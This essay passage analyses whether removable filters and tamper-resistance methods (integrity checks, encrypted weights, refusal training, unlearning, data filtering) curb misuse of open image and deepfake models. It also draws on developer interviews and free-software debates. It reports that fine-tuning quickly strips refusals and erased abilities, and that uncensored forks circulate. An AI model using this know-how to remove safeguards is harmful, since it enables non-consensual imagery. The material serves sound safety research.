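Deleting the official copy of a release doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. In May 2025 CivitAI, a site where people share image and video models, banned models designed to recreate real people's likenesses. Users then organised an effort to archive more than 5,000 of them and upload them to Hugging Face.

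The best time for a developer to add a restriction is before the first release. A filter in the first public version reaches everyone who downloads the program, even if some remove it. If the developer adds the filter a year later, copies downloaded before then won't have it, and users who dislike it can avoid it by not upgrading, which takes no skill.

### How many users change what they are given

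The argument proves that users can remove a restriction, but not that most of them will. Schneier thought copy protection was futile against skilled attackers, but he also thought almost any measure would work against an ordinary user as long as nobody could break it completely or trivially. He granted that such measures keep "the honest honest".

Research on default settings gives some idea of how often people change their software. *Do users change their settings?* (Spool, 2011) describes an experiment from the early days of personal computers. Spool and his colleagues asked people to send in their Microsoft Word settings file, and several hundred did. Fewer than 5% of them had changed any of the program's more than 150 settings. Automatic saving was off by default, so nearly everyone risked losing work if Word crashed. It was off because a programmer had filled the settings file with zeros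 as a stopgap and was never told what the real defaults should be, but the users they interviewed assumed that Microsoft had a good reason for it.

A University College London study also found that Windows 10 users kept a default that didn't suit them. The default sets the hours during which the system will not update itself automatically. According to MSPoweruser's *Researchers prove Microsoft does not care for Windows Home users*, the researchers judged these hours inappropriate for 97% of their subjects. Most home users didn't know the setting existed, and those who did were unlikely to change it.

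People are more likely to change a default setting when they know about it and care about it. In a British survey from March 2015, reported in Statista's *Share of individuals who tried changing privacy settings on their personal profiles*, only 28% of respondents said they had never tried to change the default privacy settings on their social media profiles.

None of these studies covers AI filters, and there are reasons to expect more people to change a filter than a setting in Word. Spool found that programmers and designers were the exception to his rule, often changing more than 40% of the settings, and they are probably common among people who install an open-source image generator. A filter is also harder to overlook than automatic saving, because users who get a black image can see that something blocked the picture. But changing a setting usually takes a few clicks, while removing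 a filter may mean editing code or finding another copy of the program.

The studies are least informative about people who misuse software. Word's users kept a poor default because they hadn't noticed it or because they trusted Microsoft's judgement. A person who wants to make a sexual picture of a classmate notices the filter at the first attempt and doesn't want to defer to the developer. Whether they remove the filter depends on how much they want the picture and how much effort they think removing it will take.

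## Ways to make removal harder

Stable Diffusion's image model works just as well after a user removes its checker. A developer who wants a restriction to last can connect it more closely to what the user wants from the software, so that removing it either breaks the program or still doesn't give the user the ability they wanted. This connection is weakest for restrictions in the code around the model and strongest when the developer trains the model without the ability in the first place.

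### Hidden code and integrity checks

A developer can make a filter harder to find by sharing the program only in compiled form, which Shevlane lists among the general protections against software piracy. Developers also obscure code, for example by giving its parts meaningless names and adding steps that do nothing. Both measures slow down anyone trying to find and alter any part of the program.

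Distributing the software as a compiled program does very little to protect the filter if the developer also publishes the source code, because anyone can compile a version without the filter. The developer therefore has to keep the source private, which also stops honest users from reading it. Rando and colleagues worked out what Stable Diffusion's safety checker covers from its public code, which would have been much harder with a compiled program. Someone who finds the filter in a compiled program can still disable it.

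An integrity check is code that tests whether someone has altered another part of the program. In a common design, the program computes a fingerprint of the file that contains the filter. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that almost certainly changes if anyone edits the file. The program stops if this fingerprint differs from the one the developer recorded. The developers of FaceFusion, a face-swapping program, added an integrity check in 2025.

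If a program has an integrity check, deleting the filter stops the whole program, which may block a user who knows only how to delete the filter. But the check runs on the user's machine, so the user can remove it too. Each further check adds work for the first person who removes them all, but not for people who download that person's copy. Because integrity checks respond to any change, they also hinder users like Ventura, and programmers who want to correct a filter's mistakes.

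A licence key restricts the whole program. Shevlane describes software that works only after the user enters a valid key, so the developer can decide who gets one and, if keys expire, whether to renew them. He expects this to be less secure than the same control on a cloud service. The developer also can't see what a keyholder does with the program. A developer who refuses keys to some people gives up the open-source principle that anyone may use the software.

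### Encrypted weights and trusted hardware

If the program merely checks for a key, a user can edit out that check and run the model anyway. Some researchers have therefore trained models to perform well only when the user supplies a secret key, so a user who edits the program but lacks the key gets poor results. Shevlane adds that weights encrypted in this way resist fine-tuning (further training on new examples).

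A customer who has the key can still pass it on with the file. Trusted hardware makes this harder by storing the key in a chip built to prevent its owner from reading it.

Shevlane's survey of methods from 2018 to 2021 includes two that make an unencrypted model hard to alter. One adds weights that leave the model's performance unchanged but badly disrupt it if somebody modifies them. The other trains a smaller, simpler model on the original's outputs. The developer releases only the smaller model, which conceals the original's structure and is less suited to fine-tuning.

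None of these methods distinguishes good uses from bad. Someone with a valid key can make any picture the model can make, so the developer still needs a filter to block harmful ones. The filter must be inside the protected part of the system, because otherwise a user could delete it and keep using the key.

Manufacturers can also embed the software in hardware that the user can't easily reach. Shevlane's example is the self-driving car, which must run its software locally because it can't rely on a strong internet connection. A car maker chooses the computer in its cars, but the developer of a home image generator would lose every user whose machine lacked the right hardware.

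Even strong hardware protections don't prevent users from training a new model on the outputs of the old one. The new model would have none of the protections, but it would learn little about the pictures the filter had blocked, since those would be missing from its training examples.

Kamachee and colleagues describe a different approach, where the developer publishes only some of a model's layers (the successive stages of its calculation) and runs the rest on a server. The user can't generate anything without the server, so the developer can screen requests and cut off people who misuse the model. But users need a connection, can inspect only part of the model, and depend on the developer to keep the server running. Kamachee and colleagues suggest using this approach before full release, to give the developer time to find problems. The protection ends when the developer publishes the remaining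 layers.

### Refusal training

A developer can instead change the model's weights and release them in full, without a key or a server. In refusal training, the developer shows a language model examples of requests that it should decline, and adjusts the weights until it declines similar ones. This protects against people who only type requests. The model remains just as open, because anyone can still inspect and adapt it.

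Fine-tuning changes how the model responds but leaves most of what it learned earlier in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 paper by Jain and colleagues that compares the effect of fine-tuning to a "wrapper" around the model's existing abilities. A small amount of further training can restore a hidden ability.

Researchers often measure durability in training steps, each of which is one small adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of examples. O'Brien and colleagues report that existing safety training has struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of training meant to undo it. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Financial Times and the AI safety group Alice tested open models without their refusals. The Financial Times needed less than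 ten minutes and no specialist hardware to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3. Google described such removal as a known technical challenge for all open models.

People can also undo safety training by accident. O'Brien and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on harmless material weakened a model's safeguards. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents may therefore weaken the model's restrictions.

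### Unlearning

Unlearning means training a model to lose an ability. A developer might train an image model until prompts that used to produce nudity result in other images. Deleting a separate filter doesn't bring the ability back, because the restriction is in the weights that make the pictures.

Some methods suppress the ability much better than others. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024) compared seven of them on nudity, which appeared in 51.5% of the original model's test pictures. The most effective method reduced this to 16.3%, and the least effective only to 51.4%. The benchmark also measured image quality with FID, which scores how much generated pictures differ from a reference set (lower is better). The original model scored 13.2 and the most effective method 15.9, but another method scored 53.4 and still left nudity in 29.8% of pictures.

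*Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that ordinary unlearning lowered Stable Diffusion 1.4's score for unsafe content from 71.13 to 8.45, and that a version designed to prevent relearning lowered it to 2.82. The two lower scores describe the models before anyone tries to restore their ability to produce unsafe content, so they show what a user would get from the official copy.

Fine-tuning can quickly restore an ability that has been erased from a model. In *GIFT*, Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025) started with a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from which a method called ESD had erased Van Gogh's style. They fine-tuned it on 20 pictures in that style. The model regained the style by step 100 and could apply it to subjects that were not in the pictures, such as cats. They concluded that erasing the style had given essentially no protection against fine-tuning. Sexual content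 also returned quickly after ESD had erased it.

They explain the problem with a result from information theory. Let *x* be an unwanted picture with its description, *z* the numbers inside the model as it processes them, and *y* the model's output. Mutual information, written *I*, measures how much one thing reveals about another. The result is:

*I*(*x*; *z*) ≥ *I*(*x*; *y*)

The numbers inside the model carry at least as much information about the unwanted picture as the output does. A model that produces no nudity can therefore still contain most of the information needed to draw it. Fine-tuning then only has to change how the model uses that information, which takes far less training than learning it from scratch.

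Circuit breaking directly changes a language model's internal activity, training the model so that harmful text produces very different activity from before while other text produces much the same activity. O'Brien and colleagues found that the method suppressed dangerous biological knowledge well as long as nobody altered the model. But it quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles with no special connection to biology.

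### Training a model to resist relearning

Tamper-resistant training is meant to hide an ability and make it hard to restore. One approach, IMMA, simulates a misuser's fine-tuning during the developer's own training and searches for weights from which that fine-tuning works poorly. Abdalla and colleagues found that IMMA blocked relearning but also damaged unrelated abilities. After they used it to protect a model against learning a particular toy tortoise, the model also became worse at learning a bass guitar.

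Their own method, GIFT, alternates between two kinds of training. The first uses safe pictures and the model's ordinary training objective, to preserve its other abilities. The second uses unwanted pictures and tries to reduce this quantity:

*L* = −*E* + *βN*

*E* is the model's average error on the unwanted pictures, so reducing *L* makes the model worse at producing them. *N* measures how far the model's internal numbers are from random noise, so reducing *L* also scrambles the information inside the model. The developer chooses *β*, which sets how much weight *N* gets. *L* includes *N* because a model that only gives bad outputs could still hold the information and quickly relearn to produce the pictures.

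Abdalla and colleagues tested GIFT on 26 objects, 10 artists' styles and sexual content, treating a separate model for each. For sexual content, they split 40 pictures between the protective training and the attempt to undo it. The treated model still produced noise or failed pictures after 500, 1,000 and 2,500 steps of fine-tuning, but it could learn safe subjects. Another 1,000 steps of training on a harmless description, a photograph of a barn and mountains, made it even more resistant. Abdalla and colleagues left the reason to future work.

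Kamachee and colleagues summarise the result as resistance to up to 2,500 steps. Abdalla and colleagues didn't compare the models beyond that point, so their test doesn't show when the protection would fail. It was much longer than the 300-step tests for *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*. However, each treated model resisted only one concept, and a developer would usually want to block several. Abdalla and colleagues also warn that more sophisticated fine-tuning might get around GIFT.

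The protection was weaker for art. GIFT blocked Van Gogh's style completely until about step 600 of fine-tuning. After that, the model began to reproduce the training pictures instead of following the user's description. A request for a cat in Van Gogh's style might produce something close to one of the 20 training pictures, with no cat in it. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the misuse. It would frustrate someone who wanted new paintings, but a person who wants sexual pictures might accept less control over the details.

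Later tests have often contradicted earlier claims of tamper resistance. O'Brien and colleagues write that other researchers could consistently undo existing methods for language models within several hundred steps, and sometimes far fewer. One such method, TAR, resisted fine-tuning poorly in two later studies and also made the model's ordinary writing less fluent. Kamachee and colleagues report that most unlearning for image models is similarly brittle. New methods that only their inventors have tested therefore warrant caution, since the inventors may not have found the best attack.

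### Leaving the ability out

A developer can also filter the training data so that the model never learns the unwanted ability. A user who wants to add that ability then needs suitable examples and enough training for the model to learn from them, whereas getting around a safety filter or a refusal only requires removing the restriction or uncovering an ability the model already has.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this on knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments). They used unfiltered text for one model and filtered versions for the others.

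The filter had two stages. The first flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, and let more than 90% of documents through. The second used a small language model to check whether the flagged documents were about dangerous biology or only used similar words. This model used less than 1% as much computation as training the main model. The strictest version of the filter skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training.

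O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote to stand in for dangerous knowledge without revealing any. A model that always chose the longest answer would get 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder test in which the model never saw the options side by side.

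On the harder test, the filtered models did no better than chance, and they performed as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject. The filtered models still resisted relearning it after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the earlier methods in the comparison. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either.

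Such an attempt can take many steps and still cost little. Each attempt took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, or 34 processor-hours. At a hypothetical rent of $3 per processor-hour, that comes to $102, or about one cent a step, so doubling the number of steps would add only another $102. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more.

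O'Brien and colleagues expect the training text to be the larger obstacle. They think a misuser might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help to assemble good text. The developers of WMDP reported spending more than $200,000 on their datasets and tests. Dangerous material might also be harder to obtain than the fairly harmless substitute used in the experiment. O'Brien and colleagues add that nobody understands well how the effort put into such a dataset relates to what a model learns from it.

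This obstacle is much lower for sexual pictures, which are easy to find. Abdalla and colleagues needed only 40 for both halves of their experiment. Kamachee and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning can always teach a model to make sexual images, even if its developer filtered its training data. They add that researchers don't yet fully understand how well filtering holds up in image models. They still consider filtering a substantial barrier, partly because people have made far fewer sexual pictures with Stable Diffusion 2.x, whose training data was filtered, than with 1.x.

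Filtering may also work better against unwanted knowledge than against unwanted behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested language models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. Those models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in only a few documents, and fails for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up from almost any text. It is unclear whether nudity is more like a precise fact or a general tendency. Drawing a body accurately requires specific visual information, but a model can learn much of it from pictures of people in swimwear.

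A model can use information it never learned if the user includes it in the request. The filtered models did well on questions about dangerous biology when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone with harmful aims who can find the right passage may not need the model much, since they could read the passage themselves. That is less reassuring for image editors, because they produce something the user's photograph doesn't contain.

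O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology, hoping this would make the true facts harder to restore. It gave no clear benefit over filtering, and often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess some of the answers.

In The Irish Times, Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, raised a different objection to filtering. He said that a model trained without dangerous material could be "naive" and fail to detect harmful use. This matters most for a cloud service, where users can't alter the model and it can refuse to help when it detects misuse. Users of an open model can remove its refusals, so leaving dangerous material out of the training data may protect better than the ability to detect misuse.

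The filtered models were small, were not trained as chatbots and answered only multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues say other ways of tampering might recover more than theirs did. Their result is still the best measured evidence here that a restriction in an open model can withstand a serious attempt to remove it.

### What developers report

Developers of open video models say little about whether they use any of these methods. Kamachee and colleagues examined the English-language technical reports for ten model families, each with more than 10,000 downloads in a month on Hugging Face. Only the Cosmos report discussed fine-tuning, unlearning or protection against tampering as a safeguard against sexual misuse. The CogVideoX report was the only one to mention testing for such misuse, and it did not mention testing after fine-tuning.

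Testing the official copy can therefore give a misleading picture of an open model's safety. A model with effective refusals and a model without the dangerous knowledge may both score well at release. The difference appears only when somebody tries to change the weights, and many users download open models to do that.

### What honest users lose

Shevlane describes the freedom to modify software as central to open source, and strong modification controls take some of that freedom away. For example, an illustrator might want to fine-tune an image model on life drawings of people who agreed to pose. She could turn off an ordinary filter, but if GIFT had made the model resistant to nudity, her results would probably be noise, because the method responds to the content of the pictures regardless of consent.

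The methods differ in how much freedom they remove. Encrypted weights and trusted hardware prevent users from studying the model as well as changing it, which also hinders safety researchers who use open weights to look for flaws the developer missed. Data filtering leaves every weight open to inspection, and users can still adapt the model to other subjects. A biologist loses the model's built-in knowledge of some legitimate topics but can give it a scientific paper along with a question. Filtering out dangerous facts therefore offers considerable protection while keeping the model fairly open. The protection is less certain for sexual images, and filtering them restricts artists more.

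Shevlane suggests that cloud services could restore some of the lost freedom. A developer could let users fine-tune a model on the company's servers after checking what they wanted to change. Researchers could send in a program that analyses the model, and the developer would run it and return the results. Many useful changes would remain possible, but each would need the developer's approval, so Ventura would have had to ask the company to fix his filter.

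## Why open-source developers add or refuse restrictions

Open-source developers choose whether to restrict their software, and few do. Only 3% of the Hugging Face demos that AI Forensics audited in 2026 moderated their outputs, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. The most detailed account of developers' reasons comes from interviews that Widder and colleagues published in 2022 about an open-source deepfake program.

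### The deepfake project and the interviews

Widder and colleagues chose this project because its members were unusually willing to discuss ethics. On its GitHub page, the project's leaders praised artistic, educational and political uses of deepfakes and refused to support non-consensual or illegal ones. No company backed the project, which accepted donations. More than 500 people were often online at once on its chat server and message board, where even discussing pornographic content led to an immediate ban.

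A leader posted the recruitment message in the chat server, and eleven people completed interviews. They included developers, testers, moderators, hobbyists and professional deepfake makers. All identified as male, most came from the United States or Europe, and the most common age group was 35 to 44. The median participant had seven years of programming experience and two years with the project. Most interviews were calls of about an hour, and two were by text chat. Widder wrote notes after each interview, discussed them weekly with his colleagues, and sorted the transcripts into themes that he revised as he went.

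Interviews with eleven volunteers from one project can show what reasons developers give, but not how common those reasons are. Widder and colleagues warn that what people say in interviews is a limited guide to what they do, and that open-source communities differ widely. They also point out that a group of men was discussing a harm that falls mostly on women, and cite a 2019 study that found that 96% of online deepfakes were non-consensual pornography. Anyone who used the program to make such pornography had good reason not to volunteer. The interviews also predate Stable Diffusion, so the participants were thinking of software that took considerable work to use.

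### Whether a removable filter is pointless

The leaders discussed a filter to detect and block pornographic content, and a visible or hidden watermark to identify a video as a deepfake. They decided against restrictions, mainly because anyone could read the source code and, as one participant put it, "just rip it out again".

The participant who disagreed expected a restriction to stop many people. He said that people who would misuse the program for pornography "just want the end result". Setting up the program already took a lot of manual work, and he thought most of these people couldn't also remove a restriction from the code. He suggested adding one as an idea for the future.

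He and the leaders agreed that a skilled person could remove a filter, so they disagreed about who the misusers are. The leaders' conclusion follows only if nearly everyone who wants to misuse the program can edit the code or find an edited copy, while his requires that many of them would give up first. He seems to have assumed that each misuser would have to remove the filter alone, but a shared copy without it would make that unnecessary.

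His remark about the difficult setup also raises a problem for his own view. People who have managed to install such a program have already shown some patience, so a filter would stop fewer casual misusers than he supposed. It would matter more in a program that is easy to install.

Widder sided with him in Open Source Initiative's *Episode 4*, a podcast interview. He compared a filter to a speed bump, which slows drivers without closing the road, and said that preventing even a hypothetical 10% of harmful uses would matter to the women it spared. He made a similar argument in Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open-source project from being used for evil?*, where he recommended thinking about misuse in terms of probability. Security professionals know they can't prevent every attack, so they start with the weaknesses that are most harmful and most likely to be attacked.

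The watermark met the same objection as the filter, although it has a different purpose. Several participants thought that deepfakes were already easy to recognise. Hobbyists and professionals label their best work because they want credit for it, and one leader considered most other deepfakes too poor to fool anyone. But the leaders were working to make deepfakes more realistic, so this argument against a watermark would weaken as they succeeded. People who want to deceive viewers also don't want credit, so they lack that reason to label their work.

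### The fork argument

One project leader thought a filter would do more harm than good. He said that if he built "a load of limitations" into the program, somebody would fork it, and everyone would switch to the fork and end up in a community without ethical guidelines or moderators.

Another participant recalled that when GitHub removed a project that music pirates used, copies of its code spread widely in response. That case differs from a filter because the removal took the whole program away from everyone, including people with lawful uses for it. Someone who never makes sexual videos has little reason to look for an unfiltered copy unless the filter often makes mistakes.

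The leader's argument can be correct, depending on how many people a filter deters and how many the community's norms would have dissuaded. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse the program, and the project's rules and moderators dissuade 10% of them, leaving 900. The leader then adds a filter, and everyone who doesn't give up moves to a fork where nobody discourages them. If 30% give up, 700 go ahead, and the filter has reduced misuse. If only 5% give up, 950 go ahead, and the filter has increased misuse. On these assumptions, a filter reduces misuse when it deters more people than the community's norms would have.

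One of the project's leaders said that people who use the program for pornography are "not going to tell us", which suggests that the project's norms dissuaded few misusers. Moderators may never reach these people, so the project loses little influence over them when they leave for the fork. The fork would be more dangerous if its members taught each other to make NCII, since it could then draw in people who would not have managed to make it alone. The project would also lose code and advice if false alarms drove honest users away.

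### What happened to roop

A later program called roop is a partial test of the prediction. Its developer put it on GitHub in May 2023. It replaces the face in a video using a single picture of the new face, whereas older programs needed many pictures and long training. Its developers wrote that they had "implemented measures" against inappropriate content such as nudity, and they told users to get consent from real people and to label deepfakes when sharing them.

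Other people did make forks without the filter, as the leader in the deepfake study would have expected. But GitHub stars, which users give to projects as public bookmarks, give no sign that everyone moved to those forks. *Generating and Detecting Various Types of Fake Image and Audio Content* (2025) lists roop with about 25,000 stars and a fork advertised as uncensored with about 1,600. Deep-Live-Cam, a descendant of roop that swaps faces in live video, had 39,000. Xataka On's *New Tool for Creating Deepfakes for Free Rekindles Debate on the Dangers* reported that, according to its makers, Deep-Live-Cam also has restrictions against nudity.

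Stars don't measure use. People can download a program without starring it, and a person who wants to make NCII has good reason not to star an uncensored program under a public account name. People also seldom remove a star when they stop using a program. On ecosyste.ms, a site that indexes open-source projects, roop had 29,760 stars in May 2025, long after its maintainer had stopped developing it, and later lists put it above 30,000.

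Hosting rules may also lower the star counts of unfiltered forks. In *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024), GitHub proposed banning projects that encourage or promote using synthetic media tools for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). A fork that openly advertised this use would risk removal, and its users might get it from another site, where they wouldn't add to its GitHub stars.

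The number of forks is no better as a measure. GitHub listed 6,742 forks of roop in May 2025, but it counts every copy a user makes through the site, including backups and copies made to propose a correction. One fork, *Roop*, has four stars and still carries the original developers' statement about blocking nudity, so counting it as a rival community would be a mistake.

It is also hard to separate the effect of the filter from the effect of roop's closure. In that copy, the maintainer explains that during their break in July and August 2023, another developer with permission to change the project added "a problematic video" to its documentation, and nobody told the maintainer for two weeks. The maintainer called this a breach of trust and no longer wanted to oversee software with such ethical issues. After that, anyone who wanted updates had to switch to another program, whatever they thought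 of the filter.

The counts are evidence against the claim that everyone would leave a filtered program for an unfiltered fork. But they don't measure whether the misusers left, and 1,600 stars could easily represent enough people to do serious harm. A proper test would compare how many people made sexual deepfakes with the program and its forks before and after the filter, and nobody has published such figures for roop.

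### Freedom 0

Some participants in the deepfake study thought forcing a restriction on users would be wrong even if it worked. They said it would require them to "actively invade our user systems". This objection rests on a principle of the free software movement, which Richard Stallman started after he couldn't fix a printer because its software was closed to him.

GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* defines free software by four freedoms:

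- Freedom 0: to run the program as you wish, for any purpose.
- Freedom 1: to study how it works and change it.
- Freedom 2: to redistribute copies.
- Freedom 3: to distribute your modified versions.

The free software movement numbers its freedoms from zero because it already had a numbered list of three when it decided, around 1990, that the freedom to run a program was more basic than the others.

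Stallman, in *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, defends Freedom 0, the freedom to run a program for any purpose, against developers who want licences to forbid certain uses. He argues that such terms would achieve little, because a state that tortures people would ignore a licence that forbids torture, and its courts would dismiss the developer's lawsuit. He adds that developers disagree about ethics, so if each forbade what they disliked, a user would have to check the terms of hundreds of components before starting a task, and many users would switch to proprietary software. He also objects to the power such terms would give developers, and says we wouldn't accept a pen whose seller decided what we could write with it, even though people can use pens to write terrible orders.

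The Ethical Source movement gives the developer more responsibility. It grew out of a protest in September 2019, when programmers learned that the software company Chef had a contract with the US immigration agency ICE. Ehmke (2020) recounts in *A Six-Month Retrospective on Ethical Open Source* that Seth Vargo, a former Chef engineer, deleted code he had written for use with Chef's software. GitHub restored it under Chef's name within hours. Ehmke then published the Hippocratic License, which forbids uses that violate the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and wrote on its website that "there is no neutral position."

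In a talk described in University of Colorado Boulder's *Coraline Ada Ehmke, Ethical Open Source*, Ehmke contrasted Stallman's wish for a printer driver with her own wish to keep developers' work from being used in human rights abuses. Stallman's examples of the printer and the pen each involve a maker and a user, and Freedom 0 protects the user from the maker. A deepfake also affects the person whose face appears in it, who neither made the program nor agreed to its use. Ethical Source asks developers to consider the safety of anyone subject to the software's use, which would include that person. Stallman leaves such people's protection to the law, under which fraud committed with free software is still illegal.

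Developers remain divided. Ruby Central's *A Vision For Ethics In Open Source Software* reports that the Open Source Initiative has declared the movement incompatible with the practice of open source, and that even supporters hesitate over legal risks. The Turing Way's *‘Ethical Source’* describes adoption of the licences as relatively limited so far. But 35% of the Open Source Initiative's voting members supported Ehmke and a colleague when they stood for its board in 2020, though neither won a seat.

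### Whether a filter violates Freedom 0

Most of this dispute concerns licences, but a filter is code. The GNU Project says that arbitrarily rejecting certain meaningful inputs may make a program less useful but does not conflict with Freedom 0. Users may change the program and share a version without what the project calls "arbitrary nuisance code". The term is disapproving, but a developer who adds a removable filter stays within the free software definition.

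The leaders' main practical objection to a filter was that anyone could remove it, but this is also what makes it acceptable as free software. The GNU Project doesn't count deliberately obscured code as source code, and it considers Freedom 1 an empty pretence on a device that won't run the user's modified version. A developer who obscures the filter's code or locks it into hardware can therefore no longer claim to be making free software.

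Stallman's essay is about licence terms, although its conclusion that "a program must not restrict what jobs its users do with it" would, on its own, rule out any filter. He also writes that developers may decide what functionality to implement and have no obligation to write features for activities they disapprove of. A developer who trains an image model without sexual pictures could rely on that passage. A face-swapping program is harder to design this way, because swapping a face in a sexual video uses the same function as swapping one in a comedy.

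The project's own licence doesn't forbid a filter either, so the leaders could add one without changing the licence. They had chosen the GNU General Public License (GPL), which requires anyone who distributes a changed version to pass on the same freedoms. One leader took this to mean that "we can't do anything" about how people use the program. A contributor said that changing the licence would require rewriting everything, and Widder and colleagues agree that the change would be practically impossible without the consent of many anonymous contributors. They also note that the leader who regretted his lack of control had helped to choose the GPL.

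The complaint about invading users' systems is stronger against some restrictions than others. A filter that runs on the user's computer can work without sending the developer any information, and the user can delete it. One of the project's leaders learned more from its crash logs, which he said sometimes showed him that people were making pornography. A restriction that sent reports of misuse to the developers, or that was hard to remove, would be much closer to an invasion.

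### Whether the tool is neutral

Many participants thought the person who makes a deepfake is responsible for it. One said that blaming the project would be like blaming the people who make paint and canvas. Others compared the project with Photoshop, which people have long used to put one person's head on another's body. One of them accepted that face swapping could do more harm than Photoshop, but still wanted to leave its use to the user's conscience.

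Widder answered in the podcast that a tool's design makes some uses easier than others. You can throw a gun like a Frisbee, but it works badly as one, and it would be hard to kill someone with a Frisbee. A program that puts a chosen face into an existing video makes one kind of picture much easier to produce than paint does. Its developers can also make particular uses easier or harder, as the dissenting participant proposed.

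Even if the neutrality argument were correct, it would not settle whether developers should add a filter. The argument is about who deserves blame after a misuse, but even a blameless developer could use a filter to prevent some misuse with little effort. The leaders seemed to accept this in practice, because they banned people who asked for help with pornography even though they thought the program could be used for both good and bad.

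A better objection is that restrictions burden honest users. One participant thought it would be bad to "hamstring a wonderful technology" because a couple of people might misuse it. The 96% figure suggests that misuse was far from rare, but it counts videos online, not the program's users. A few people may post many of the videos while hobbyists keep their experiments private.

### Whether deepfakes are coming anyway

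Other participants thought their choices made no difference because the technology would spread regardless. The original face-swapping algorithm was already circulating widely, and several other programs did the same job. One leader believed somebody had probably used the project to try to influence an election, but said that person would otherwise have used another app. He also said deepfakes would have arrived without him.

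Widder accepts that development would continue without any one volunteer, though perhaps more slowly. Many open-source projects are short of help, so it matters where skilled people spend their time. The available programs were also less interchangeable than the argument requires. One professional deepfake maker in the study doubted that any other open-source program could match one rival project.

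Ehmke answers the same excuse with a parable, adapted from the computing pioneer Edmund Berkeley. A rich stranger asks a locksmith to open a safe, and the locksmith doesn't know whose it is. He reasons that if he refuses, the stranger will go to the second-best locksmith, so he takes the job. The safe contains plans for a superweapon, which the stranger uses to conquer the world.

The parable is persuasive about the locksmith's responsibility, since he did open the safe, but his refusal might not have changed the outcome, because the second-best locksmith might have opened it too. Whether a refusal changes the outcome depends on how good the alternatives are and how easily people find them. Makers of NCII could find them without much difficulty. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) counted 17,200 GitHub stars for the face-swapping program that it describes as the most popular NCII generator.

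The argument is mainly about whether to stop developing deepfake software, and developers can add a filter without stopping. The argument also becomes true partly because developers believe it. If each project leaves out a filter because the others have none, people who want to misuse the software can choose any of them. If the most popular projects all had a filter, unfiltered alternatives would be harder to find and perhaps worse. Widder and colleagues note that this would be difficult to arrange because the developers are scattered among volunteer groups, companies and governments that don't coordinate.

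### Filters as norms

Widder and colleagues think the participants judged technical restrictions too literally. The participants saw no use for a filter because it couldn't stop misuse. But a restriction can also set a norm, a shared expectation about how people should use the program. Every user who triggers the filter learns what the developers object to, even if they never read the project's rules. To go further, they have to remove the filter deliberately, and they can't then claim they didn't know the developers objected.

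The project already set norms in other ways. Its leaders published their statement, banned people who asked for help with pornography, and refused to teach them. One leader called this refusal the best control they had. It had some effect because the software was difficult to use, and users cannot remove it by editing code. But it applies only to people who ask for help and admit what they want it for, whereas a filter applies to everyone who runs an unaltered copy.

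One leader had no objection to pornography between consenting adults but still supported a complete ban on helping with it in the forums, because he couldn't tell whether the person in a given video had agreed or was even an adult. He accepted that the ban would turn away some people who had done nothing wrong. The leaders were willing to accept that drawback in their forums, but they wouldn't add a nudity filter to their software, where it would also block some legitimate uses.

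The project had motives for its public statement besides concern for victims. Google had removed the project from its search results, and GitHub had put its page behind a login. One leader said the project's statements were a response to this treatment, and he adopted a code of conduct because GitHub made it a condition of lifting the login requirement. Developers would have a further reason to publish such statements under a rule like the one GitHub proposed in 2024, by which it would judge a project partly on what the project promotes. A statement can therefore benefit a project even if it prevents no misuse. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* notes that one face-swapping project has a "zero-tolerance" policy on sexual content but no real technical barrier to making it.

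The evidence that these norms reduced misuse is thin. Widder and colleagues write that the leaders' efforts had clear effects, but as evidence they cite users who believed the developers were doing all they could. One of those users doubted that the developers could build a detector, though the leaders had discussed building one. The leader who found pornographic uses in the crash logs chose to overlook them because the logs helped him improve the program.

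Programs built on roop offer a little evidence that developers who reuse code can also adopt the norms of its original developers. Deep-Live-Cam's developers could have dropped the restriction, but they told the public that they had one. They also describe their program in much the same words as roop's developers did, as a contribution to the AI media industry that helps artists animate characters and model clothing. But copying a paragraph takes almost no effort, and some developers may keep a filter only because they never got around to removing it.

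## When friction should reduce misuse

A removable filter can't stop anyone who is willing to take it out or find a copy without it. Any reduction in misuse has to come from people who want to misuse the tool but won't go to that trouble. The participants in the deepfake study disagreed about how many such people there are, but the case for friction depends on other things as well. It has four premises:

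1. Many would-be misusers are casual. They would misuse a tool if it were easy, and they give up when it takes effort.
2. The restriction catches what these people try to do.
3. The restriction raises the cost of their easiest route to the result.
4. The people who persist or turn to something else don't make up for the harm that the restriction prevents.

### Objections to the premises

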